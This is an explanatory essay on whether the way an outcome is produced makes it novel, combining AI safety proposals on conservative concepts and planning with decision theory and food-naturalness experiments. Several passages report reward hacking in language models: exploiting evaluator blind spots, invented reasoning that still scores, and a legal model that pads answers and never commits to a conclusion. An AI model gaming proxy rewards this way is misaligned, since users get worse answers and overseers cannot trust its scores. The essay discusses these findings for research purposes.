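# Whether unfamiliar means make a familiar outcome novel

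## What the question is and why it arises

An outcome is novel when it is unlike anything people have experienced and judged before. Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) would have AI systems avoid novel outcomes, because people know much better what they think of familiar conditions than of strange ones. Anyone who applies such a rule has to decide whether an outcome includes the way it came about.

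The usual example is a burrito. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, and has been discussed since at least March 2016, when Paul Christiano wrote the comment *It seems critical to distinguish* (2016). In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky considers an AI whose task is to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. The AI can buy ingredients and cook them, or it can build nanomachinery, which works at the scale of molecules, to assemble the burrito. If the two burritos match in every respect anyone would think to check, is the second one a novel outcome? It is a familiar food, but nobody has ever eaten anything made that way.

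The *end state* is the condition of the world once a task is over, described without saying how it came about. The *means* are the actions, technologies and organisations that produce it. The *history* is the whole sequence of states and actions, including the end state, which machine-learning researchers call a trajectory. The two burritos have different histories and, as far as anyone has checked, the same end state.

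### Proxy objectives and strange solutions

Nobody can write down everything people want, so designers give an AI system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for the real one. People used proxies long before AI. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth notes that people care about education and measure test scores, or care about health and count steps. Such measures work tolerably until people make them their targets, an observation known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on how the law applies to AI, gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code, giving them a reason to write more lines whether or not the lines did anything useful.

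A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the solutions tend to be strange as well as bad. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. Two are ordinary and each appears 49% of the time; the third is strange and appears 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant score, which is very high for the strange answer, and comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's usual output, the reward is a good guide to acceptability, and their correlation works out at about 0.88. But a system that maximises the reward gives the strange answer every time, and average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

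Poor knowledge of an option can also make an agent more likely to choose it. *Goodhart's Curse* has an agent choose among ten actions by estimated value. Five are worth \$10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about \$2. The other five would each lose \$20, and the estimates are off by about \$100. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten. Unfamiliar means are likely to resemble the second group, because people have little experience from which to estimate their effects.

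Neth analyses a third route, using a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several good features that all use limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that an optimiser that maximises the proxy drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on it could go to one the proxy includes. In Neth's two-feature example, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ must satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and true value is $x + y$. Maximising happiness alone ends near $(4.25, 0)$. True value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began at $(3, 3)$, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it began at $(2, 2)$. Neth uses the second case to show that maximising a proxy does not always do harm.

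A description of an end state is itself a proxy objective. If the description mentions the burrito but not the drains, a change to the drains is a *hidden side effect*, one that the means cause but the description omits.

Current systems show the general pattern. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong optimisation pushes language models towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy is unreliable. It also discusses training that rewards only a checkable final answer. A sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning then earn the same score, so the training does not favour the sound derivation. The workshop paper *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained on a reward for surface features, which came to write longer answers with more citations and jargon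 and never committed to a conclusion. The reward had no penalty for abstaining, and the paper includes a proof that always abstaining is the optimal policy under such a reward.

Results of this kind are one reason to keep the outcomes an AI brings about close to familiar ones. Another is that people may not be able to judge very unfamiliar outcomes reliably. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander (2018) points out that rival moral systems agree on ordinary cases, such as whether to steal from the poor, but disagree at the extremes. Taken far enough, one system recommends filling the universe with drugged rats, and another recommends spending all one's time singing hymns. He argues that people learned their moral concepts from ordinary cases, which never determined what the concepts imply elsewhere. If he is right, people's answers about a very strange world depend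 on accidents of how each of them learned the words.

However, Alexander's argument does not settle whether the burrito counts as novel. People have plenty of experience judging food, but little judging a world in which machines assemble lunch from molecules. The dispute is over which of the two an AI's overseers should ask about.

### Restricting the goal and restricting the plan

Yudkowsky's proposal has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first, a *conservative concept*, restricts what counts as the goal. In his example, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and some enormous powers of 9. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and admits far less, and "primes between 3 and 19" admits even less. A conservative learner looks for a simple rule that admits as little as possible. With burritos, the advantage is that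 nobody has to list the poisons. An AI shown a burrito with botulinum toxin as a bad example may still allow ricin, whereas one that stays close to five wholesome burritos has no reason to add either.

*Conservative planning* restricts how the AI gets a burrito. Other things equal, the AI prefers plans that resemble the usual ways of getting one, or that resemble plans people have already approved, so it shops and cooks. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* has a similar definition and adds that the AI would avoid nanotechnology where the task did not especially need it. The rule is therefore a preference that allows exceptions, and an AI with a good reason to use nanotechnology could flag that step for a person to check. The definition also combines two standards that can conflict, since theft is a customary way of getting a burrito but not an approved one.

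Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces shows conservative concepts and conservative planning working separately. One very early idea for aligning an AI was to train it on smiling faces as instances of what it should bring about. The simplest concept that fits the training cases also covers microscopic smiley faces made of molecules, and a strong optimiser would make those because a given amount of matter yields far more of them than of people. A conservative concept rules them out by admitting only smiles on real human heads whose owners feel pleasure. The AI could still produce qualifying smiles by inventing a new drug or building living heads with nanotechnology. Conservative planning rules out those methods, and leaves the AI with existing drugs such as heroin and with people born in the usual way. But an AI that planned conservatively and still had the simplest concept could fill warehouses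 with smiley stickers from ordinary printing presses.

With both restrictions in force, the AI hands out heroin. Every element of that history is familiar, but the result is terrible. Yudkowsky agrees, and claims only that it is closer to what the designers wanted than a world of molecular smileys. So something can be familiar without being good, but its familiarity means people can tell whether it is good.

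Yudkowsky also objects that a powerful optimiser working under a rule of conservatism will search for whatever the rule mistakenly allows, so the rule becomes one more proxy. Christiano, in the comments on the *Open subproblems* page, doubts that anyone should build the restriction in by hand. He would have people reject plans with large side effects and let the system learn from the rejections. He adds that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage against one without the restriction. These objections concern a particular way of building AI, and a person who learns case by case which plans to reject still has to decide how to judge the nanomachinery.

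### Whether the means count

One answer, the *outcome-only view*, is that only the end state bears on novelty, because it is what people care about. A diner who wanted a burrito and got one has a familiar outcome, even if nanomachinery made it. But if the machinery is still running in the drains after lunch, that is part of the end state, and it makes the outcome novel. Someone who holds this view can therefore take every warning about nanomachinery seriously, as a warning about results. The view also keeps the rule usable. Almost every invention is an unfamiliar way of getting something people already had, and a rule that marked all of them as novel would do little to identify which ones deserve attention.

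The *precautionary view* is that unfamiliar means count toward novelty because they may have side effects nobody has looked for. Another of Yudkowsky's tasks, on the *Open subproblems* page, is to paint every car on Earth pink. An AI might do it with nanotechnology that keeps copying itself after the last car is painted. "All cars are pink" would then be true of the end state but would leave out the continued copying. Cooking has side effects too, but people have had a very long time to find them.

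Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give this view a mathematical form. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large loss is possible. Once it is used to high rewards, a new scheme offers it little gain and some chance of that loss, so it avoids the scheme. If its expected value drops below a set level, it hands control to a trusted mentor. They define novelty relative to the agent's whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and a moment is novel if a short program reading that history could pick it out by halting there. The first lunch assembled by nanomachines could be novel in this sense even if the lunch itself was ordinary. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that simple unprecedented events of this sort happen only when a mentor brings them about first. The guarantee is theoretical because no computer can exactly run the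 idealised agent it assumes. They penalise novelty because they regard it as a cue to danger.

The outcome-only view and the precautionary view may agree completely about what matters, but they disagree about how far to trust a description of the end state. A complete description would include every lasting side effect, so knowing the means would add little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unmentioned features gives some reason to side with precaution when the optimiser is strong, because it can do better on the features described by sacrificing those omitted. That reason is much weaker when the optimiser is weak or the description omits little of importance.

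A third answer, unrelated to danger, is that means matter because people value them. Someone who wants a dinner cooked by a friend does not get it from a machine that delivers the same plate of food. Such a preference is neither irrational nor hard to represent mathematically. Neth observes that a utility function, the formal ranking of how good states of the world are, can include concerns such as fairness and justice. It can likewise rank histories, so that two histories that end in the same state differ in value.

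The precautionary answer and the answer from what people value often give the same verdict, but they are separate objections to unfamiliar means, and their verdicts differ if someone proves the means harmless. Suppose engineers account for every atom and show beyond doubt that the nanomachinery made a burrito, switched itself off and changed nothing else. Someone who objected only as a precaution should then call the burrito familiar. But anyone who cared whether a person cooked the friend's dinner still has a meal of a kind they have never had before, because the proof doesn't change how it was made. The verdicts can also differ the other way, since people may not care at all how a factory makes a paint even though the process leaks something nobody has tested for. Answering the precautionary concern therefore takes a safety study, while answering the other takes a study of people's preferences.

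### The order of the judgement

The judgement therefore starts with a description of the outcome, because a side effect is hidden only relative to some description, and a careless description will make almost anything look familiar. The next step is to find out whether people care about the means. If they do, the means belong in the description, however much evidence there is that they are safe. If they don't, the means matter only for the side effects they might have unnoticed, and the next task is to estimate those, using experience with similar processes where there is any. It makes sense to choose a measure of novelty only after these steps, because they determine whether it should apply to end states or to histories, and the two kinds of measure will give different numbers for the same outcome. The last step is to act on the result by letting the plan go ahead, changing it, or showing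 the unfamiliar part to a person first.

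## Deciding whether the way an outcome came about is part of it

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes the *culmination outcome*, which is the final state of affairs, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes the process of choice, and in particular who did the choosing. In his example, a guest at a garden party is delighted if the host leads her to the most comfortable chair. If she has to choose for herself, she takes a worse one, because she doesn't want to be the guest who grabbed the best seat. An observer who records only where she sits will think she contradicts herself, but Sen explains that she also cares about how she came to sit there. Being led to the best chair and rushing to it have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes, so she can consistently like one and dislike the other.

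A culmination outcome is an end state. A comprehensive outcome is close to a history, but it can also include the options a person turned down, which a list of states and actions would miss. Mamou (2018) retells an older example of Sen's that depends on those options in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A visitor may take one of two desserts, and the host will eat the other. The visitor takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered the two apples. These choices form a cycle, and they look irrational until the description of each outcome includes whether the visitor left the better apple for the host.

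Decision theory allows the description of an outcome to include how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the character of an act can be a property of every outcome the act might have. But the mathematics works equally well with "a burrito" and "a burrito that nanomachinery assembled", so the choice between these descriptions needs some other basis.

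### When any detail may count

If the description of an outcome can include the process that produced it, it is hard to say how much of the process to include. No two burritos have exactly the same history. One went into the oven at noon and another at five past, and their tortillas came from different sacks of flour. If all these details are part of the outcome, every burrito is unprecedented, and a rule against novel outcomes forbids everything. Nobody would follow such a rule to the letter, so in practice the verdict would depend on who wrote the description. An engineer who wanted approval for the nanomachinery would write "a burrito", an opponent would write "the first burrito ever assembled from molecules", and both descriptions would be true.

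Decision theorists face the reverse of this problem. Most of them hold that rational preferences are *transitive*, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses a counterexample from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have been in the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, but he has a sensible explanation for them. The usual solution is to split "home" into two outcomes, home with cowardice and home without it. Maurice's preferences are then transitive, with home without cowardice first, followed by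 Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice.

However, the same repair works for anyone. Filipović's second character, Herb, is buying shares and wants only a good return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of Fiat whenever Volkswagen is the alternative. Herb seems confused, but he too can get a consistent ranking by splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". In general, any cycle $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$ becomes the ranking $A_B \succ B \succ C \succ A_C$, where $A_B$ is A when the alternative is B. If people may always do this, no set of preferences violates transitivity.

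If the description of an outcome can include any detail, every preference is acceptable in decision theory, and every outcome is unacceptable under a rule against novelty. Both therefore need a limit on which details count.

### Broome's limit

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If staying at home really would be cowardly, the cowardice makes that outcome worse, so Maurice has a justifier and may count "home" as two different outcomes. Someone who prefers a burrito baked at noon to an identical one baked at 12:05 has no justifier.

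Broome also offers a version that limits preferences instead of descriptions. People may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a justifier. He regards the two versions as essentially the same condition. The indifference version is easier to use for judging novelty, because an overseer can first write down everything known about how the burrito was made and then ask which of those facts matter.

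Broome does not settle which preferences are rational. Filipović shows this by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to go and see some. On Broome's account, feeling silly is a justifier if it makes the outcome less good. But to find out whether it does, it seems that one must already know whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two evenings as different. And if his feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of Fiat should not.

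Filipović argues that every limit of this kind faces one of two difficulties. If which details count depends on the person's own interests, Herb's whims count. If it depends on something outside the person, we need a further theory of what people may reasonably care about, and its answers will vary with context, since what is cowardly in one place may be prudent in another. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity does not hold everywhere. The equivalent for novelty would be to adopt the outcome-only view, which would mean ignoring the garden-party guest.

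James Dreier proposes another test. He would ask Maurice to imagine a choice he can never face, between mountaineering and staying at home with the cowardice somehow removed. If Maurice would stay at home, his ranking is consistent after all. Mamou objects that a person can pass this test for reasons that have nothing to do with the original circle, and that Maurice would have to make a great many imaginary comparisons before he could settle on a description. Filipović adds that Herb could pass it too. These objections count against using Dreier's question to test rationality, but it is still a good way to find out what someone values. If a person says that home without the cowardice would be best, we learn that the cowardice bothers him rather than being at home.

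Franz Dietrich and Christian List take a different approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They represent preferences as depending on properties of the option itself, of the option in its context, or of the context alone. For example, containing beans is a property of a burrito itself, being the biggest on the plate is a property of the burrito in its context, and the host's watching is a property of the context alone. The framework doesn't settle which properties are legitimate reasons, but people who use it must state which ones they are relying on. If an overseer had to list "made without a human cook" as a reason for calling a lunch novel, others could dispute that reason.

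A rule about novelty also requires less than Broome needed, because he wanted to know what any rational person may prefer. We avoid novel outcomes to stay where people's judgements are dependable, so the rule only has to consider the preferences of the people who will live with the result. Those preferences count only if they would survive accurate information and some thought, as Herb's probably would not.

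A complete answer to Broome's question would settle only whether two outcomes are different, and different outcomes can both be familiar. Most people would distinguish a dinner cooked by a friend from the same dinner cooked by a restaurant, but both are familiar to them. For unfamiliar means to make an outcome novel, people must care about some feature of the means, and that feature must be new to them.

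### Elliot's restored landscape

The philosopher Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) argues that origin matters even when the finished thing is perfect. Elliot imagines a mining company that wants to dig up a stretch of wild land and promises to restore it afterwards. The promise relies on what he calls the restoration thesis, that creating something of equal value later fully makes up for destroying what was there. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the restored land could be indistinguishable from the original, but he thinks it would still be worth less, much as a flawless copy of a painting is worth less than the painting. People value wild land partly because nobody made it, and the company cannot restore that quality.

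In another of his examples, someone receives a beautiful carved object and treasures it, then learns that the carver made it from the bone of a person killed for that purpose. The object looks the same, but few people would still treasure it. If that reaction is reasonable, a fact about the past can lower a thing's value without changing any of its present features.

An obvious objection is that many natural things, such as disease, are bad. Elliot accepts this. He claims only that a natural origin can add to a place's value, as beauty or rarity can, and that other considerations may outweigh it.

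The comparison with forgery is more open to objection, because a company that puts up a sign explaining what it did has not deceived anyone, as a forger does. Andrew Light, in *Ecological Restoration and the Culture of Nature* (2000), distinguishes restorations offered as an excuse for new damage from those that repair past damage. Elliot's argument is strongest against the first kind. It gives much less reason to think poorly of volunteers who replant a hillside that someone else stripped a century ago.

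Light's point also exposes a confusion in the original case, where people made the restored land but a company had also wrecked what was there before. The carved bone example has the same defect because it involves a murder. To test whether human origin matters by itself, one would compare a forest that grew back unaided after a fire with an identical forest that people replanted after the same fire. Someone who is indifferent between those two but dislikes the mining company's forest objects to the destruction. Elliot's conclusion about the company would still stand, but it would not support the idea that a thing is worth less because people made it.

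Some people also value landscapes, such as terraced hillsides and old hedgerows, for the work that went into them. These cases count against the view that human origin always takes value away. They count even more against the view that only the outcome matters, because people who love a terrace for the generations who built it also care about its history, even if they want a different history than people who prize natural origins.

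Elliot's argument fills part of the gap in Broome's by giving a reason someone could have for ranking two identical end states differently. It takes experiments to find out whether ordinary people do rank them differently, and whether they do so for that reason.

### Experiments on processing and content

Most of the relevant experiments concern food, where a researcher can vary how a product was made while keeping its contents the same. Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran many of them. In *The Meaning of “Natural”* (2005), he asked American college students and adults from the Philadelphia jury pool to rate how natural things were before and after changes such as freezing, mixing, domestication and genetic engineering. The ratings depended more on how a thing had been processed than on what it contained. Inserting a gene from another species lowered them the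 most. Domestication lowered them much less, although it alters an animal's genes and body far more.

Those comparisons changed the contents as well as the process. A cleaner design is to change a product and then reverse the change. In one experiment, 196 adults waiting at Philadelphia's main train station filled in a questionnaire about either water or tomato paste. Some of the water had lost its natural minerals and got them back, and some had gained minerals and lost them again. The tomato paste went through the same steps with sugar. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the twice-processed water about 30 points less natural than the original, and the twice-processed paste about 20 points less natural. They also tended to rate these products as less natural than ones processed only once, whose contents had changed, though that difference was small and not always statistically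 reliable.

The same people also rated how acceptable each product was, and these ratings fell less, by between 5 and 8 points for water and about 15 for tomato paste. Acceptability is the better guide here because Broome's test concerns preference, and someone can notice that water has been through a factory without much minding. It is also unclear whether participants accepted that nothing had changed. The questionnaire described minerals as "added and then removed", and a wary reader might have suspected that the process left a trace.

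In *Are additives unnatural?*, Scott and Rozin (2017) had 152 students rate the naturalness of organic milk and orange juice with an ingredient removed or with more of the same ingredient added. Removing it lowered the ratings by about 29 points and adding more lowered them by about 33. Another 191 students rated dogs and corn plants after a genetic change whose only effect was a lighter colour. Unmodified dogs and corn scored 88 and 90. With a gene removed they scored 43 and 45, and with a gene added both scored about 41. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from a scientist having intervened at all, whatever the scientist did.

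Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with a considered concern for history. They asked 191 American adults about ingredients, such as calcium, that had been taken out of milk. Participants rated the calcium as less natural when the description also said it would be added to another batch of milk. Its past and its contents were the same in both descriptions, so participants must have been responding to the idea of an additive.

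A low naturalness score also doesn't show that something is unfamiliar. In the drinks experiment, ordinary commercial milk scored 48 and organic milk 91, though few foods are more familiar to American students than ordinary milk. People can think a process is unnatural after living with it all their lives, so a dislike of the artificial is no evidence that artificial means make an outcome novel.

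In *Preference for Natural* (2004), Rozin and colleagues asked students and a representative sample of American adults directly about their preferences. Many participants preferred the natural version of a food and gave health as the reason. The great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did when told to suppose that the natural and artificial versions were equally healthy, and a majority still did when the researchers specified that the two were chemically identical. The preference was weaker for medicines than for foods. When pressed, many people said that natural things were simply better.

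If these participants believed what the researchers told them, they preferred one history to another that ended in the same state. Sen's distinction allows for such a preference, but anyone who holds the outcome-only view has to explain it away.

### The outcome-only reply

One explanation is that shoppers use processing as a sign of risk because they don't usually have a chemical analysis to hand. The habit is sensible, and it persists even when they read in a questionnaire that two products are identical. On this account, people who prefer the natural version care only about effects, but they are using a rule of thumb where it no longer applies. A less charitable explanation is that the preference is simply a bias, like the reaction to calcium on its way to another carton.

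Both versions predict that the preference will weaken or reverse when the sign indicates the opposite. Scott, Rozin and Small tested this in *Consumers Prefer “Natural” More for Preventatives Than for Curatives* (2020). They started from the idea that people believe natural products are safer but weaker. People should then want natural products more for prevention than for cure, because safety should matter more to someone who is healthy and strength more to someone who is already ill.

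In an online experiment with 1,004 Americans, participants preferred the natural version more strongly for prevention than for treatment in all nine scenarios, which ranged from vitamin deficiency to wood stains. The effect was modest, averaging 0.27 standard deviations. Another 800 participants chose a cold remedy, knowing that some of them would receive the product they picked. Among those choosing something to prevent colds, 73% picked a natural product, compared with 55% of those choosing something to treat one. A moral or aesthetic attachment to nature would not obviously produce this difference between prevention and treatment.

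The most informative experiment had 1,505 participants choose between a natural and a synthetic drug for an infectious disease. Some read that the natural drug was safer and weaker, and others read the reverse. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a preference for the natural drug.

| Purpose | Natural drug safer but weaker | Natural drug riskier but stronger | Midpoint of the two |
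|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the disease | 5.58 | 3.39 | about 4.5 |
| Curing the disease | 4.48 | 3.85 | about 4.2 |

When the natural drug was the riskier one, people who wanted to prevent the disease preferred the synthetic drug. That counts strongly in favour of the outcome-only reply, because if they valued natural origin regardless of risk, a few lines about side effects would not have changed their minds.

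The last column, calculated from the published averages, is mild evidence against it. If people cared only about safety and strength, swapping the two descriptions should have swapped the answers, and the midpoint should have been 4. It was about half a point higher for prevention and less than a fifth of a point higher for cure. Doubts about the descriptions don't easily explain this, because participants' own ratings of risk and strength moved by almost the same amount in both directions. So participants seem to have had a small preference for natural origin that the stated effects do not explain, along with a much larger response to those effects. However, they may have been thinking of the environment or of risks that might appear years later, which the scenario did not cover.

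Another of the experiments asked 402 people how important safety and strength were to them. Their answers accounted for 53% of the difference between prevention and cure in the preference for natural products. The preference itself was substantial for both purposes, and the analysis did not try to divide it up, so the figure does not mean that safety and strength explain half of it.

Trust seems to be part of the rule of thumb as well. Scott (2017) argues in *The Nature Of Natural* that people treat naturalness as a sign that they can trust a product, and that they want it more when they have no other sign, for example when they do not know the brand. The preference is real, but it is a response to missing information, so people who rely on naturalness in this way would presumably stop asking how a product was made once they trusted the brand.

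Some objections appear not to be about information. Scott's dissertation also includes work with Yoel Inbar and Rozin, published in 2016, on attitudes to genetically modified food. In their American sample, 64% of people opposed such food, and 71% of the opponents agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits or how minor the risks. Taken at face value, this is a moral objection to the means, but someone convinced that the risks are large may agree with the statement without seriously imagining that they are small. Edward Royzman and colleagues made a similar argument in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* (2020), and concluded that the opposition is mostly about consequences.

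Scott and colleagues found a weaker sign of moral concern. They asked 604 people to imagine buying a cold remedy with one top priority, either the most ethical product or the best balance of risks and benefits. Preference for the natural remedy was stronger when the priority was ethics, at 5.71 versus 5.29 for prevention and 5.33 versus 4.65 for cure. Many people evidently associate natural products with ethics, but the experiment cannot show how much weight they give that association when nobody has told them to put ethics first.

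Overall, these results favour the outcome-only reply for most of what people say about natural food and medicine, but the reply has not explained the rest. The participants were mainly Americans answering short questionnaires, so the size of the unexplained part elsewhere is unknown. A rule of thumb can also become something people value for its own sake. Someone might begin to cook at home because it is healthier and end up loving it, and proof that restaurant food is just as healthy would not make the love of cooking a mistake. Whether a preference counts depends on whether the person keeps it after learning the facts, not on where it came from.

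### Procedures people live under

Food may be a poor place to look for people who value means, because safety is so prominent there. *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004), by the economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer, looks at work and politics. It argues that people gain well-being from how decisions are made as well as from the results, because some procedures give them a sense of autonomy, competence and belonging. One piece of evidence is that self-employed people tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees, even when the researchers allow for income and hours, which suggests that people value being their own boss apart from what it pays.

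Frey and Stutzer's political evidence comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how much citizens can decide by popular vote. In a survey of about 6,000 residents, people in cantons with stronger voting rights were more satisfied with their lives. Better policy might explain that, so they compared citizens with foreign residents, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. The foreigners gained less from living in those cantons, and the researchers attribute the difference to the value of being able to take part.

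The comparison is ingenious but not conclusive, since voters may choose policies that suit voters. Defenders of the outcome-only view also have an answer that they lacked in the case of natural food. Satisfaction is a state of mind, so if voting makes citizens happier, a full description of the end state would include that happiness. Defenders of the view can therefore accept all of Frey and Stutzer's data and still deny that the procedure matters apart from its effects.

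Suppose a canton secretly stopped counting votes and let a committee choose, and the committee happened to choose exactly what the voters would have chosen. If the citizens never found out, they would have the same laws and feel the same satisfaction. Many people would still say that something had gone wrong and that they would not want to live there. For anyone who says so after thinking it over, the procedure is part of what they want.

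### A test that varies only the means

The test of whether the means belong in a description is whether people's considered preferences change when only the means change and the end state and all its effects stay fixed. The experiments above show several ways this test can go wrong, most of them avoidable.

The person running the test should first write down the full end state, including anything the means would leave behind. For the nanomachinery, that means a burrito, no working machines in the drains, the usual amount of waste and the same people employed. Both histories that participants compare should end in exactly this state, and participants should be asked afterwards whether they believed that. If someone replies that there must be some residue, they have answered a question about safety, and their preference should not count as one about means.

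A second version should reverse the usual associations, as in the drug experiment, by making the customary method the riskier one. If preferences change as much as the risk does, people were using the method as a sign of risk. If they change less, the difference roughly shows how much the method matters by itself. Another version should specify that nobody in the story ever learns which method was used. This removes effects such as disgust or pride, which are part of the end state, and leaves only what people want to be true whether or not anyone knows it.

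Participants should then hear the best arguments for ignoring the means and for caring about them, and answer again after they have had time to think. It also helps to ask what they would give up for their preference. If it disappears when the other burrito costs a few cents less, a rule about novelty probably doesn't need to protect it.

When preferences do change with the means, we need to find which feature of the means is responsible. Philip Pettit's account of desire, which Mamou discusses, holds that people are moved by the properties of a prospect, so a man can want to go to the cinema because of the film and not want to because going would disappoint his mother. Similarly, "nanomachinery made it" covers many properties, and people may care about only one of them.

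Adding a third burrito can show whether people care about a familiar feature of how the food was made or a new one. Participants compare a burrito that a friend cooked, one from an automated frozen-food factory, and one that nanomachinery assembled, all identical on the plate and in their effects. If they prefer the friend's and are indifferent between the other two, they value a human cook. "Made without a cook" then belongs in the description of the outcome, but it does not make the nanomachine's burrito novel, because they have eaten meals made that way for decades. If they instead rank the factory burrito level with the friend's and the nanomachine's below both, they care about something that only the nanomachinery has. That feature is new to them, so the outcome is novel even though the food is ordinary. The same design would work for a public office, comparing identical decisions reached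 by a familiar official, an existing automated procedure and an AI.

People will sometimes still disagree, and an average can hide the disagreement. If nine diners in ten are indifferent to the means and the tenth cares a great deal, the means belong only in the description of the tenth diner's lunch. If the preference disappears whenever participants fully accept that the effects are the same, the description can leave out the means, but their side effects still need to be estimated.

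## Estimating the hidden side effects of unfamiliar means

People who don't care how a thing was made may still want to know, because the method can be a clue to damage they would otherwise miss. The precautionary view turns this into an argument:

1. A description of an end state lists a few features, such as the food on the plate and the condition of the kitchen.
2. Any means of reaching that end state also changes features that are not on the list.
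3. Customary means have a record. People have used them many times and have found out, sometimes painfully, most of what they change.
4. New means have no such record.
5. An optimiser that ignores the unlisted features may choose means that damage them, if that helps with the listed ones.

So if a cook and a nanomachine produce burritos that fit the same description, the nanomachine is more likely to have done harm that nobody has noticed. On the precautionary view, that is enough to call its burrito novel until somebody has checked for such harm.

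A means can have a partial track record. A new oven shares nearly everything with the old one, so most of what people know about baking still applies, whereas molecular assembly shares very little with cooking. The point about optimisers is also stronger in some settings than in others. A powerful optimiser may tend to pick harmful means, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, while a cook who picks an untried recipe has no particular tendency to pick a harmful one.

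### When inspection is enough

Knowing the means helps in estimating side effects only to the extent that inspection of the finished state is incomplete. If somebody could examine that state completely, including its by-products, and recognise every harm in it, knowing the means would add nothing to the estimate. A burrito that passed this inspection would be harmless whether a cook or a nanomachine had made it. The conclusion of the precautionary argument would then not follow, even if all five of its steps were true.

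Let $p$ be the chance that a process has a harmful fault, judged before anyone inspects the result, and let $c$ be the share of such faults that the inspection catches. If the inspection never rejects a sound process, the chance that a process has a fault even though its product passed is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)}.$$

The means affect the result through $p$, which is higher for an untried process than for a customary one. The outcome-only view relies on the case $c=1$, where the result is zero whatever $p$ is. When $c=0$, the result equals $p$, and the means are the only basis for the estimate.

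Complete inspection is difficult. The inspector has to look in the right places, including the drains, and look late enough for slow effects to appear. He also has to recognise a harm when he finds it, which he may not do if it is a chemical that nobody has studied. Knowing the means helps him decide what to look for. A chemist who knows that bacteria made a powder will test it for bacterial residues. So learning the means can increase $c$ as well as change $p$, and even someone who holds the outcome-only view has a reason to ask how the burrito was made.

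### A numerical example

Suppose a customary process has made 10,000 lunches and harmed nobody. If each lunch independently had the same chance $r$ of causing harm, the chance of no harm in 10,000 lunches would be $(1-r)^{10{,}000}$. This falls below 5% once $r$ exceeds about 3/10,000, so the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 0.03%.

A new process has no record, so suppose people give it a 10% chance of having a harmful fault, and an inspection catches 90% of such faults. Out of 1,000 processes like this one, 100 have a fault, and the inspection misses 10 of them. The 900 sound processes also pass, so 10 of the 910 that pass are faulty. That is about 1.1%, more than thirty times the 0.03% bound for the customary process. To match that bound, an inspection would have to catch about 99.7% of faults.

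| Share of faults caught | Remaining chance of a fault, starting from 10% | Remaining chance of a fault, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.003% |

The starting figure matters as much as the inspection does. Someone who starts at 1% needs to catch only about 97% of faults to match the customary process. But the 10% in the example is an assumption, and there is no standard way to improve on it. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating chances from a record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to what has been observed. After 10,000 harmless lunches, the formula gives a 1/10,002 chance, or about 0.01%, that the next one does harm. For a process nobody has tried, it gives one half, which is far too high for a new brand of oven. The starting figure has to come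 from experience with similar processes, and people will disagree about whether molecular assembly is more like food processing or more like releasing an organism.

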